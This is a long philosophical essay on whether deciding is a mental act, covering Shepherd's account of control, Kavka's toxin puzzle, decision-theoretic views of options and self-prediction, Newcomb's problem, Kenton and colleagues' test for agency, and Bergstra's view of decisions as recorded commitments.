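Strawson relies partly on his own experience, in which the content of a thought seems to arrive while he waits. Seli accepts that Strawson has this experience but suspects that Strawson's beliefs about agency may have shaped it. If so, the experience adds no support to those beliefs. Seli cites an experiment by Lynn and colleagues in which people read essays against free will. People usually perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are, and this tendency was weaker in those who had read the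 essays. The experiment tested bodily movements, so it bears only indirectly on thinking. Seli's suspicion also applies to everyone else, since a person who is sure that she authors her decisions may feel that she does because she believes it.

Seli's other objection is about control. Strawson says that people can make a thought occur "only by doing something else", such as setting their minds to it, and he takes this to show that the thought isn't their action. Seli considers this standard of control much too strict. Someone dividing 1216 by 8 doesn't know that she is about to think of 152, and if she did, she wouldn't need to calculate. So controlling her thinking can't require knowing exactly what she will think. Seli also argues that people don't have direct control even over what Strawson does count as actions.

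Seli compares thinking to a washing machine. Turning it on is enough to make the clothes tumble in one particular way, even if nobody knows which. But the comparison can also support Strawson's view. Whoever turned on the machine washed the clothes intentionally but didn't intentionally put the red sock on top. Similarly, the diner may intentionally get herself to decide on something without intentionally deciding on the stew. Unlike the arithmetic question, the menu has no right answer that she can aim at and check her result against.

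### The argument from control

Shepherd turns this worry into an argument, although he thinks that it fails in the end. It goes roughly like this:

1. If deciding on the stew is an intentional action, the diner must control what she decides at the moment when she decides it.
2. People normally control an action by bringing what they do into line with an intention, as Magic Johnson did with his hook shot.
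3. Before she decides, the diner intends only to decide what to order, and that intention doesn't mention the stew.
4. Her existing preferences can't supply what the intention leaves out, because deliberating may change them right up to the moment of deciding.
5. So it is unclear what could guide her to the stew at that moment, and therefore unclear how she controls what she decides.
6. Unless someone can explain how she controls it, there is little reason to count deciding as an action. Perhaps she only acquires an intention.

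For the fourth step, Shepherd draws on a formal theory of choice by Franz Dietrich and Christian List. In this theory, each option has certain properties, and only some of these move the agent at a given time. Her "motivating reasons" are the propositions that can move her. She ranks any two options by comparing the combination of motivating reasons true of one with the combination true of the other, and she is disposed to choose the highest-ranked option from any set.

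Suppose the diner at first cares only that the stew is filling, so the stew ranks first. Then she imagines the fish and remembers the lemon sauce she had in Lisbon. The sauce becomes a motivating reason, and since it matters more to her than a filling meal, the fish now ranks first. She hasn't changed how much weight she gives to anything. Thinking about the fish only added a reason, and another minute of thought might add one more. With the theory, we can work out what she is disposed to choose at each point, but not when she should stop thinking.

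Shepherd quotes Jenann Ismael, who compares deciding to trying to follow a path in the sand that your own footsteps are making. You can't stray from the path, but it doesn't guide you either.

Brian O'Shaughnessy sides with the opponents of the mental-act view on this point. According to Shepherd, he holds that decisions are not intentional actions, and his reasons seem to come from noticing something like this problem. Wayne Wu takes a similar but more cautious view. He thinks people control their deliberation, but finds it plausible that they don't directly control the intentions it produces.

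Defenders of the mental-act view might look for another attitude that guides the decision, such as the diner's desire to act on good reasons or to order whatever is best. Shepherd answers that such desires are just as open-ended as the intention to decide, because they don't specify what is best. If she first judges that the stew is best, it is then unclear how she controlled that judgement. And anyone who thinks that people can decide against their better judgement must also think that they control those decisions, so the control can't consist in following the judgement. McCann's idea that the diner intends to decide exactly as she does doesn't help either, because he says that this intention has no earlier attitude behind it, which makes it mysterious how she could control its formation.

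### Shepherd's answer

Shepherd's own solution starts from Randolph Clarke's example of Sue, who swivels her hips while dancing free-form to the Grateful Dead. She hadn't planned the swivel, and her intention to dance didn't specify it, but it was intentional. Sue has learned a repertoire of movements. Her intention to dance puts them in order, and it adjusts as she hears the music and notices the other dancers. Shepherd concludes that an open-ended intention can control a specific movement if the agent is skilled and pays attention in the right way.

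He thinks deliberating is a skill of the same kind. Its movements are mental operations such as imagining, comparing and hypothesizing, and people get better at using them with practice but can also deliberate badly. Shepherd imagines Dave in front of the milk in a supermarket, torn between whole milk, which he likes on his cereal, and skim, which would help him lose weight. Dave has promised his wife that he'll stop buying whole milk. If he forgets the promise, buys whole milk and then sees her face at home, he will think he deliberated poorly.

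According to Shepherd, forming an intention is another operation in people's repertoire, and they know how to perform it at will. They need this ability because time for deliberating often runs out. When a waiter is standing at the table, for example, deciding on something may be better than thinking further.

Shepherd uses attention to explain how the decision comes to be about the stew in particular. While the diner is attending to the stew, or to something in its favour, she recognizes a sign that it would be appropriate to decide on it. Her intention to decide what to order then directly generates an intention to order the stew. The new intention gets its content from what she has just recognized, so the earlier intention didn't need to be about the stew.

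Shepherd supports the comparison between mental and bodily control with research on neurofeedback, in which people see or hear a signal that tracks their own brain activity and learn to change it. Some participants have learned to control the firing of individual neurons this way. These studies suggest that people control mental operations and bodily movements by overlapping mechanisms. But as Shepherd describes them, the participants were changing brain rhythms, activity in the visual cortex and the firing of neurons, not forming intentions about what to do. The studies therefore don't show that forming an intention is one of the operations people control.

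### Does it stop the regress?

Shepherd's account stops the regress that Ryle described. The diner decides intentionally because she intends to decide, and she didn't have to decide to have that intention. It arose because she was hungry and unsure what to order, and the menu was in front of her.

However, the problem of control recurs with her recognition that it would be appropriate to decide on the stew, which gives her decision its content. If that recognition simply came to her, something she didn't control fixed what she decided, which is close to what Strawson said. If she controlled it, Shepherd has to explain how, and he has already rejected an appeal to judgement on the same ground.

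His best defence is that Sue's dancing has the same structure. She doesn't control what she hears, and what she hears helps determine when she swivels her hips, but few people would conclude that the swivel merely happened to her. If intentional actions could never take their details from things the agent doesn't control, very little skilled movement would be intentional. This seems a fair reply, and it greatly weakens the argument from control. Deciding can still be an act even if its content comes from somewhere else.

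But the comparison assumes that the diner performed a mental act, whereas the opponent holds that she only came to have an intention. Sue clearly moved her hips, and the only question is whether she did it intentionally. Shepherd's account explains how the diner could control an act of forming an intention if people perform such acts, but it gives less reason to believe that they do.

Shepherd also concedes more to the other side than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that acquiring an intention without first deliberating isn't an intentional action, and he acknowledges that this is an unwelcome consequence of his view. To soften it, he says that deliberation can be extremely quick. A shopper choosing between two identical tins may notice that they are alike, be unsure for an instant and see that it doesn't matter. She might then take this as a sign that deciding on the left-hand tin is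 appropriate, and decide on it. But Shepherd says she might instead just acquire the intention to take it, which wouldn't be an action. To an observer, and perhaps to the shopper, the two cases would look the same.

A second concession affects much more ordinary decisions. Shepherd thinks that when a person deliberates, judges one option best and has no competing motivation, the judgement may cause the intention by default, so that the person acquires it passively. Suppose the diner thinks for five minutes, concludes that the stew is clearly better and isn't tempted by anything else. Most people would say that she decided on the stew, but on Shepherd's account she may not have performed an act of deciding. So even if he is right, many of the things people call decisions fit the view that deciding is not a separate act, and acts of deciding occur mainly when judgement alone doesn't settle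 what the person will do.

Shepherd also points out that his opponents agree that people perform many mental actions while deliberating, such as dragging their minds back to the problem. He thinks they need a special reason to deny that forming an intention is another. But they can reply that even if every step of the traveller's journey is an action, it doesn't follow that her arrival is one too.

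### The toxin puzzle

If deciding is an act that people can perform at will, we should be able to pay them to do it. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes such an offer. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you would drink the toxin.

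If your plan at midnight is to collect the million and then change your mind, you don't intend to drink the toxin, and the scanner will detect that. A million dollars would be worth a day of illness, but drinking the toxin won't get you the money, because by the afternoon you will either have it or not. You know tonight that you'll then have an excellent reason not to drink the toxin and no reason to drink it.

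The contract also rules out obvious tricks, such as hiring a hypnotist, arranging to forget the facts, or agreeing to sign away your savings to a party you detest if you don't drink. In Kavka's story, you end up gritting your teeth as midnight approaches, muttering over and over that you will drink the toxin.

Kavka concludes that intentions are "only partly volitional". If they were inner performances, you could form one at midnight just by watching the clock and performing it then. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act based on reasons for acting, so those reasons constrain what we can intend, just as evidence constrains what we can believe. Hieronymi's witness similarly can't believe in the butler's innocence just because the belief would be useful.

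This is awkward for the mental-act view. Nearly anyone could raise a finger at midnight for a million dollars. If deciding to drink the toxin is the act of forming an intention to drink it, it's puzzling that you can't do that for the same money. A defender can't reply that you can decide to drink it but can't intend to, because on Mele's account deciding to drink it is forming the intention.

The best reply explains the problem differently. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, argues that having no reason to drink isn't in itself what stops you from intending to drink. You also know that you won't even try to drink, and nobody can consciously intend to do something while convinced that they won't try. In normal people, the lack of a reason and this conviction go together, so Mele invents a man called Ted who has one without the other.

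An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any liquid toxin near him, as long as it won't kill him. The genius leaves Ted alone only when he knows that Ted will drink the toxin intentionally. Ted has drunk toxins by mistake and in his sleep. When the billionaire offers to make him rich for intending to drink a toxin, Ted is certain that he will drink it whatever he intends. He reasons that he may as well intend to drink it and get the money, since it will make him ill either way.

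Ted then starts to worry. He has learned that people act intentionally only if they act for a reason, and he has no reason to drink the toxin. If he is sure that he won't drink it intentionally, it's doubtful that he can intend to drink it. But he also knows that he never loses an intention unless he carries it out or intentionally abandons it. Tomorrow he'll have no reason to abandon this one, because he will end up drinking the toxin anyway. So if he forms the intention, he will keep it, and it will lead him to drink intentionally in the usual way. He tells himself that he has a great reason to form the intention, "so I'll just form it", and settles on drinking the toxin in his kitchen at 12:01, in a milkshake to hide the taste.

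If this story is coherent, someone can form an intention for the sake of having it, without any reason to do what he intends. The story is extremely contrived, and Mele finds it instructive that such a contrived case is needed. Other writers disagree about which intentions people can form. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes a popular explanation on which reasons for forming an intention must be reasons for acting as intended, which would rule Ted out. The paper's own explanation is that Ted can form the intention but ordinary people can't.

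Mele's diagnosis lets a defender of the mental-act view say that you fail to decide because you don't meet a condition for deciding. Opening a door is an action, even though nobody can open a door that is already open, whatever reward you offer them. Coffman's condition that you be unsettled about whether to drink the toxin would explain the failure in a similar way, since at midnight you have settled on not drinking it.

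A million dollars would give you reason to keep reconsidering whether to drink the toxin. But each time you did, a day of illness would count against drinking and nothing would count in favour, because the money depends on what you intend tonight and not on what you do tomorrow. So however hard the prize makes you deliberate, it can't make you come out in favour of drinking. Strawson's picture would lead us to expect this, because it holds that setting your mind to the question is up to you, while the answer depends on your reasons.

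Defenders of the mental-act view can answer this objection if they accept that deciding is an unusual kind of action. People can raise a finger for almost any reason that makes raising it worthwhile, but they can normally decide to do something only for reasons that favour doing it. They may have more freedom when those reasons don't favour one option over another. If the billionaire offered you a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to take the left-hand one of two identical tins tomorrow, you could probably earn it, since you would have nothing against taking that tin. Ted compares his own situation to a tie, in which someone can let a coin toss determine what she intends. He lets the prize determine what he intends.

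Ted wanted the money from the moment he heard the offer, but he came to intend to drink only when he told himself that he would form the intention. Someone who denies that deciding is a separate act could say that the thought of the prize gave Ted his intention, just as the thought of lunch gives other people an intention to eat, and that he did nothing further. They would still need to explain why the intention came when it did. Mele's paper doesn't settle the question, because it refers to forming intentions without arguing that forming one is an act.

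## Decisions in decision theory

Decision theorists study which option a chooser should take, given how likely she thinks various outcomes are and how much she wants each one. This requires a set of options and a way of ranking them, but no account of what goes on in her mind when she takes one, so decision theorists don't need to settle whether Ted did anything to form his intention. Decision theory therefore fits the selection view well, since that view doesn't depend on what happens inside the chooser either.

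### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory its classic form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) lists the four parts of his system: possible states of the world, consequences, acts, and a preference relation over the acts. For Savage, an act is a function that assigns one consequence to each possible state of the world.

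Suppose the diner suspects that the fish may be off. Ordering the fish is then the function that assigns an excellent dinner to the state in which the fish is fresh, and a night of illness to the state in which it isn't. Ordering the stew assigns a good dinner to both. If she thinks the two states equally likely, and a number called a utility measures how much she wants each consequence, her problem looks like this:

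| | Fish is fresh (probability 0.5) | Fish is off (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the fish | 8 | −4 | 2 |
| Order the stew | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities in the different states, weighted by the probability of each state. For the fish, that is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2, which is lower than for the stew, so she should order the stew. The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that tables of this kind have been standard since Savage.

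Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, dropped the division between acts and states in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He regarded what people do as part of nature, so he treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions, which are things that can be true or false. An act, in his words, is "a proposition which is within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". The diner chooses the stew by making it true that she orders the stew. Jeffrey weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

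EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

Here A is the act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is the utility of outcome O. For the diner, both methods give the same numbers, because her order is not evidence about the fish. The methods can differ when an act is evidence about the state of the world.

Neither method includes an act of deciding. The table is the same whether the diner agonizes for an hour or orders in a second. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains that rational choosers need only act as if they maximized expected utility. They needn't calculate it or even have the concept.

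### Why selection might be enough

The best argument for the selection view is how much it covers. The same kind of table fits a firm setting a price, a mouse turning left in a maze, a chess program moving its queen and a tourist taking the early train. An economist can explain the firm's price by its expected profit without asking whether a firm can form an intention. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, points out that researchers in artificial intelligence use decision theory while assuming that they could predict a machine's actions from its design and inputs. So the choices in question don't require any special freedom. Schwarz compares falling out of a helicopter, where you will hit the ground whatever you believe or want, with reaching a junction on a hike, where the way you turn depends on your beliefs and desires.

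Observers can also test claims about selection by watching behaviour. Following Frank Ramsey, decision theorists have proved that if someone's preferences among acts are consistent in certain ways, there are probabilities and utilities on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. These results are called representation theorems. An observer can therefore use her choices to estimate what she believes and wants, predict what she will choose next, and check the prediction. For example, if a bet pays 200 when it rains and she would either buy or sell it for 90, he can put her probability of rain at 90/200, or 0.45. Nobody has a comparable test for whether the diner actively formed her intention or merely acquired it.

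These advantages are real, but a theorist has to work out which rows belong in the table before filling it in, and that is hard to do without saying something about what a decision is.

### What the options are

*Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, criticises theorists of choice for usually starting from a well-defined set of options and rarely asking where it comes from. Expected utility can't determine which propositions are options, because any proposition can have an expected utility. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. It has enormous expected utility, but there is no sense in which you ought to bring it about now.

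Brian Hedden discusses the problem in the chapter "Options and the Subjective Ought". The subjective ought concerns what you should do given your own beliefs. If you have good reason to think that some pills are painkillers, you subjectively ought to give them to a friend with a headache, even if they are really rat poison.

Hedden argues against the obvious proposal that your options are the things you can in fact do. In Hedden's counterexample, a hiker named Jane comes to a creek. She can ford it, look upstream for an easier crossing, or turn back. Fording it would be best, because she could carry on without a detour, and she is able to do it. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she would get across, so it would be bizarre to call her irrational for staying out of the water. The proposal goes wrong because fording the creek means getting across it. Given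 that she fords it, the probability that she tries and fails is zero, so the outcome that worries her most doesn't affect the calculation.

Hedden sets three requirements for options. You must be able to take each of your options, you must believe that you can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. If Jane's options were whatever she believes she can do, they might include something she can't do. If they were whatever she knows she can do, a twin with the same beliefs who faced an impassable creek would have different options. Hedden concludes that your options are the decisions you are now able to make. Jane can decide to ford the creek, to look upstream or to turn back, and being swept away is one possible outcome of deciding to ford it.

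This requires that what Jane is able to decide depend only on her beliefs and desires. Hedden argues that it does on any attractive theory of deciding. On Michael Bratman's theory, for instance, you can decide to do anything unless you believe the decision would be ineffective.

Hedden's proposal also lets a theorist count the good and bad effects of deciding itself. In Kavka's story, you get the million dollars for intending at midnight to drink the toxin, whether or not you later drink it. In a table with rows only for drinking and not drinking, the prize doesn't properly belong to either row.

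If Hedden is right, the subjective ought applies only to mental acts, and the selection view loses much of its appeal. A firm or a mouse would have options only if it could make decisions in some sense beyond taking one course rather than another. But Hedden's argument doesn't show that deciding is an act, because he assumes that people can bring about their decisions. Someone who thinks people simply find themselves with intentions could use nearly the same table, treating its rows as the intentions Jane might end up with.

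*Options must be external* (2020) argues that two of Hedden's requirements conflict. The first is that people must be able to do whatever counts as an option for them, and the second is that the same beliefs and desires always bring the same options. The paper uses cases like Harry Frankfurt's, in which someone secretly stands ready to interfere if a person is about to decide the wrong way. Suppose Jane has a twin with the same beliefs and desires, and a hidden device would stop the twin from deciding to turn back. By the first requirement, deciding to turn back is not an option for the twin. By the second, it isn't an option for Jane either, though no device would stop her. Since such a twin is possible for any decision, nobody would ever have any options. The paper's solution is to let options depend on more than the chooser's mental states. That seems better than dropping the first requirement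 and telling people that they ought to do what they can't.

It may also be possible to keep bodily acts as options. A blog post, *What are our options? (again)*, objects that Hedden is wrong to attribute to Jeffrey and David Lewis the proposal that Jane's case refutes. Hedden quotes a later remark in which Jeffrey describes an option, roughly, as a sentence that the agent can be sure is true if he wishes it to be. Jane can't be sure of getting across, so on this account fording the creek isn't an option for her, but stepping into the water is. However, someone who wakes up with a numb arm may not be sure that she can raise it, and then it seems she can be sure only of deciding or trying to raise it.

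Schwarz thinks it is unsatisfactory to treat options as decisions. He proposes that the objects of choice are special propositions that don't transparently describe any act or decision. But he still needs decisions to explain what a person can do. It isn't enough that some change in her psychology would bring the thing about, because some change in her beliefs would make her believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which she can't do at will. Schwarz therefore supposes that beliefs and desires cause a decision, which then causes the act. On his account, a person can do something if some decision available to her would bring it about. Opponents of the mental-act view could accept this, because a passively acquired intention could play the same causal role as a decision.

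### Predicting your own choice

An observer may think it 70% likely that the diner will order the stew. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that the diner can't assign any such probability herself while she is choosing. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates this strong claim from a weaker one, that she may assign probabilities to her options but can't be certain that she will take any given option or that she won't.

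The strong claim would be a difficulty for Jeffrey's theory. The probability of an outcome given an act is usually defined as the probability of both divided by the probability of the act, and if the strong claim is true, the act has no probability. Rabinowicz thinks a more cautious version of the theory could survive, because someone might have probabilities for outcomes given her acts without having probabilities for the acts themselves.

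Spohn and Levi both measure probabilities by the bets a person would accept. Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, can be shown with the numbers in the diner's table, where the stew is better than the fish by 4. Suppose someone offers her a bet that costs 10, in the same units as the table, and pays 15 if she orders the fish. Her net gain would be 5, which exceeds the stew's advantage, so she should take the bet and order the fish. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, the ratio of price to payment is the same, but the net gain is only 2, so she should refuse. Her probability of rain gives the ratio she considers fair for a bet on rain, but only the size of the gain matters for a bet on her own order, so there is no fair ratio and no probability for it to measure.

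Levi first supposes that the diner does have a probability for ordering the stew. Someone offers her a bet on the stew that costs as much as it pays, so the best she can do is break even. Taking this bet and ordering the stew is as good as anything else she could do, so Levi thinks she should be willing to take it. But only someone certain of winning would pay the full prize for a bet, so she must be certain that she will order the stew and not the fish. Levi also holds that an option isn't open to you if you are certain that you won't take it. It would follow that people can only choose what is rational, and principles of rational choice would never rule out an option that is open to them. Levi avoids this result by denying that the diner has probabilities for her options.

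Rabinowicz replies to Spohn that taking a bet on the fish isn't the same as deciding to order it. The diner can be sure of winning only if she is sure that she will act rationally, and in that case she is already certain of what she will do. Even the weaker claim rules out that certainty. He replies to Levi that people may be willing to do two things together but not one of them alone. For example, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be glad to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes.

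Rabinowicz does accept an improved version of Spohn's argument. Offering the diner a bet that she will order the fish gives her a new reason to order it, so the offer changes the probability it was meant to measure. But he concludes only that betting is a poor way to measure such probabilities. This seems right, because a probability can exist even if one way of measuring it changes it.

Spohn also argued, more simply, that the diner will order whatever she likes best, so a probability for her own order would be of no use to her. Rabinowicz answers that it might save her from thinking hard about a dish that looks unattractive and she is unlikely to order. Probabilities for one's own choices also help explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and believes that Death has predicted his destination and will be waiting there. The more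 he leans towards Damascus, the more likely he thinks it is that Death is there, and the better Aleppo looks. As he starts leaning towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better again.

This didn't persuade Levi, who replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. On the other side, *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts many of the arguments for the strong claim and suggests further uses for these probabilities. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, think that some of the apparent disagreement comes from different uses of words such as "credence", but that the claim has a valid core.

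Hieronymi's story about adoption counts against the strong claim, because in it you are confident of what you will do while still making up your mind. Levi and Spohn still seem right that you can't make up your mind by predicting what you will do, because being likely to adopt a child isn't normally a reason to adopt one. A chooser therefore has to treat her own choice differently from the weather, even if she can assign a probability to both. That difference doesn't appear in a record of what she selected.

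### Is Newcomb's problem a decision?

The same dispute matters for a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. Someone who predicts such choices with 99% accuracy has already predicted yours. He put the million in the closed box if he predicted that you would take it alone, and left it empty if he predicted that you would take both.

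| | He predicted the closed box alone | He predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

On Jeffrey's formula, the probability of each outcome depends on what you do, since your choice is evidence of what he predicted. If utility is proportional to money, taking the closed box alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So by this formula, you should take only the closed box.

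But the million is either already in the box or not, and nothing you do now can change that. If p is the probability that it is there, the closed box is worth p × $1,000,000, and both boxes together are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Causal decision theorists, who count only what an act would bring about, conclude that you should take both. Many of them regard the puzzle as a counterexample to Jeffrey's theory.

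Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, reports that in 1983 Jeffrey thought Newcomb's problem might wreck the whole approach, but that by 2004 he no longer considered it a genuine decision problem. He compared such problems to Escher's staircase, a drawing of stairs that seem to go up all the way round and end where they started. According to Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, his reason was that people facing the boxes have too much evidence connecting what they do with what the boxes contain to regard their choices as causes of the outcomes, or to see themselves as choosing freely.

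Joyce disagrees. He argues that a person's beliefs about an act she could perform immediately are closely tied to the immediate causes of her performing it. She can therefore create new evidence about what she will do, and this can outweigh the evidence from earlier correlations. For example, as she settles on taking both boxes, she gains excellent evidence that she will take both. Joyce concludes that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions, and that Newcomb's problem is a real decision and a counterexample to Jeffrey's theory.

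Accurate prediction alone surely doesn't rule out a decision. Even if the diner's husband can guess her order 99 times out of 100, she still decides what to eat. The person facing the boxes also affects the outcome, because it is up to her whether she leaves with the extra thousand. So Joyce seems right that this person has something to decide, whichever choice is rational.

Jeffrey and Joyce disagreed about whether the chooser makes a decision, and both appealed to her state of mind, which the selection view leaves out. On that view there is nothing to dispute, because she has two options and anyone in the room can see which one she takes. Jeffrey thought that she must also be able to see her choice as making a difference. Joyce answered him by describing what the chooser can believe about her own choice.

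### Would it have acted differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) try to identify decisions by experiment, without first assuming who is deciding or what they want. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy (the rule connecting what it observes with what it does) if its actions affected the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it intends only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. Now an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse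 learn this over many trials. If the mouse starts going left, it has adapted its policy. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, it should also adapt by heading away from the side where the cheese usually is.

In a further test, the experimenter checks that the mouse's direction depends on what that direction can achieve, by stopping it from affecting where the mouse ends up. If the mouse was choosing a direction to get the cheese, moving the cheese should no longer change its direction.

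Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm with a rock. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Like the rock, the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. It responds to the temperature, but if someone replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch the machine on when the room got too cold, making the room even colder. If its designers had known about the change, though, they would probably have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The training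 process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy stays fixed once training ends.

Later formal work also draws conclusions from how choices change with circumstances. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) presents an algorithm that mixes two interventions on an agent's environment in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's best decision changes. These switching points help reveal how the variables in the environment affect one another.

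The definition improves on the selection view as Powell applies it, which implies that even the thermostat makes decisions. The test of adaptation helps explain why most people disagree, and it doesn't require an inner act. But it can't distinguish the diner's order from the man's stepping into the shower. He would have stayed out if he had known the water was freezing, so his action also passes the test, even though he never considered whether to step in.

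The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a model leaves out a real decision, the method will instead label whatever that decision directly affects as a decision. If a model of the restaurant included the waiter's notepad but not the diner's choice, the method would label what the waiter wrote down as the decision.

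## Decisions made in a role and put on record

People usually consult the written record first to find out what judges or company directors decided, whereas a waiter's notepad would be an odd place to look for a diner's decision. On the public-commitment view, there is no decision without a written record. Jan Bergstra has given the most detailed definition of this view.

### Bergstra's conditions

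*Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (Bergstra, 2012) lists six conditions. Suppose a town council allows its head of libraries to close branches by written order, and one Monday she signs an order closing the Mill Road branch.

1. She acts in a specified role, with explicit intentions and an explicit expectation of how her decision will help to realise them. She intends to cut costs, and she expects the closure to cut them.
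2. Her act produces a decision outcome, which is a tangible piece of information. Here it is the signed order.
3. The outcome may prompt other people to put it into effect. The caretaker reads the order and changes the locks.
4. Deciding is the final phase of a longer process, which in her case included months of reports and meetings.
5. It plausibly involves following a protocol. Bergstra's example is the sale of a house, where the sellers check just before the transfer that the buyer has insured it and that they have all the keys.
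6. The preparation fixes what the outcome will say. The head of libraries has the wording in front of her before she picks up the pen.

The role gives the order its force. If the caretaker had typed and signed the same words, nobody would have had any reason to act on them. Once the head of libraries has signed, she doesn't have to do anything more. Others will act on the order because it came from someone in her position. If they ignore it, she has still made a decision, but it has no effects.

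The sixth condition conflicts with Mele's view, because by Monday the head of libraries may have been certain for weeks about what to do. On Mele's account she decided earlier, if she decided at all, and signing the order carried out her intention. For Bergstra, the signing is the decision and everything before it was preparation. He does say a decision ends a phase of indecision, but he describes that phase partly as a time when other people are waiting for the outcome.

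In his earlier paper, Bergstra also excludes selecting from a fixed menu of options, voting, and working out what to do and immediately doing it, though these might otherwise meet his conditions. The first exclusion is awkward, because the diner literally selects from a menu, and hers was the one case that nobody disputed. Bergstra's example of an appointment suggests a solution. A committee chooses one of the available candidates, and a higher body then appoints her. He calls the committee's part a choice and the appointment a decision. Similarly, the diner might choose the stew in her head and decide on it by ordering, since the kitchen acts on what she tells the waiter. But then she would make no decision if she helped herself from a buffet, which is hard to believe.

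### What the driver does instead

Bergstra uses the term "action determination" for working out what to do and doing it straight away. One of his examples is a driver approaching a light that has just turned red. She has to determine whether to stop and, if so, whether to brake hard or gently and whether it matters if she ends up slightly over the white line. If she carries on, she has to determine how fast to go. A customer waiting to be served does something similar when he keeps reconsidering whether to stay or leave the shop.

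Both may think about what they are doing and do it rationally, but neither produces information for anyone to act on. The driver goes directly from seeing the light to pressing the brake, usually with no time for anything in between.

Bergstra's definition would explain why "I decided to brake" sounds slightly odd, since the driver produced no record. But it doesn't explain why the sentence sounds natural from a driver who was tempted to keep going, because she produced no record either. The definition gives her hesitation no special importance.

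### Why decisions become rare

By this definition, people make far fewer decisions than they think. Bergstra accepts this and admits that his position depends on "a sufficiently exotic definition" of taking a decision. He also concludes that animals make no decisions, because they don't produce storable, meaningful information that encodes their intentions and expectations. He is less sure of this conclusion, and says it might be wrong on biological grounds or be a reason to rework the definition.

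Bergstra thinks large groups rarely decide either, because he doubts that they have intentions. His example is the Hedwige polder, a piece of reclaimed Dutch farmland on the estuary that leads to the port of Antwerp. Deepening the shipping channel for larger vessels damages the estuary's wetlands, and the government considered flooding the polder to make up for the loss. The Dutch parliament produced a package that called for improving the channel, preparing to flood the polder, and looking for alternatives that would save it. Bergstra argues that the polder could be flooded without anyone having decided to flood it, since a series of votes might lead to that result even if no agent behind them intended it.

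Bergstra says that software agents "choose without deciding". A program that steers a car selects one action after another, but it doesn't need to store explicit intentions and expectations, or consult a collection of earlier decision outcomes, before acting. It also lacks a role that would give its outputs authority with others. Bergstra finds it hard to imagine an artificial agent with such authority unless it impersonates a human who has it.

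Bergstra nevertheless calls deciding an advanced feature for software, "though not an inaccessible feature". Suppose a hospital's purchasing program stores the aim of keeping a month's supply of each drug, along with a forecast of what each order will achieve. It issues dated orders and checks earlier ones before issuing more. The hospital's rules tell staff and suppliers to treat these orders like the chief pharmacist's, and everyone knows they come from a program. This program seems to meet his conditions, provided a stored aim counts as an intention. The authority he found hard to imagine seems the easier condition to meet, because a hospital can grant it by changing its rules.

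Bergstra is more hesitant about a person who prepares a procedure and leaves a machine to run it. If an official works through the steps by hand to arrive at the outcome, he calls this a decision without hesitation. If the procedure runs automatically, outside the official's immediate control, he suggests calling it an implicit decision or perhaps no decision at all. (Courts have since had to rule on automated decisions of this kind.)

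### Organisations that act without deciding

Researchers who study organisations often start from an action, such as a company buying a computer, and then look for the decision behind it. Mintzberg and Waters (1990), in *Does Decision Get in the Way?*, objected that "decision" is a construct and that organisations often act without any decision an observer could identify.

Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) develop the objection in *Opening up Decision Making*. They take a decision to be a commitment to action, and give examples in which the commitment is missing or hard to find. An executive at General Motors said that he often didn't know when the company had made a decision, because someone would summarise a developing position and the others would nod. According to another story, the managers of a large car maker hired consultants to find out who in the company had decided to introduce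 a major new model. Possibly nobody had. Someone may have made a clay model of a speculative design, someone else may have seen what it meant for the engineering, and thousands of other small steps may have led to the new car.

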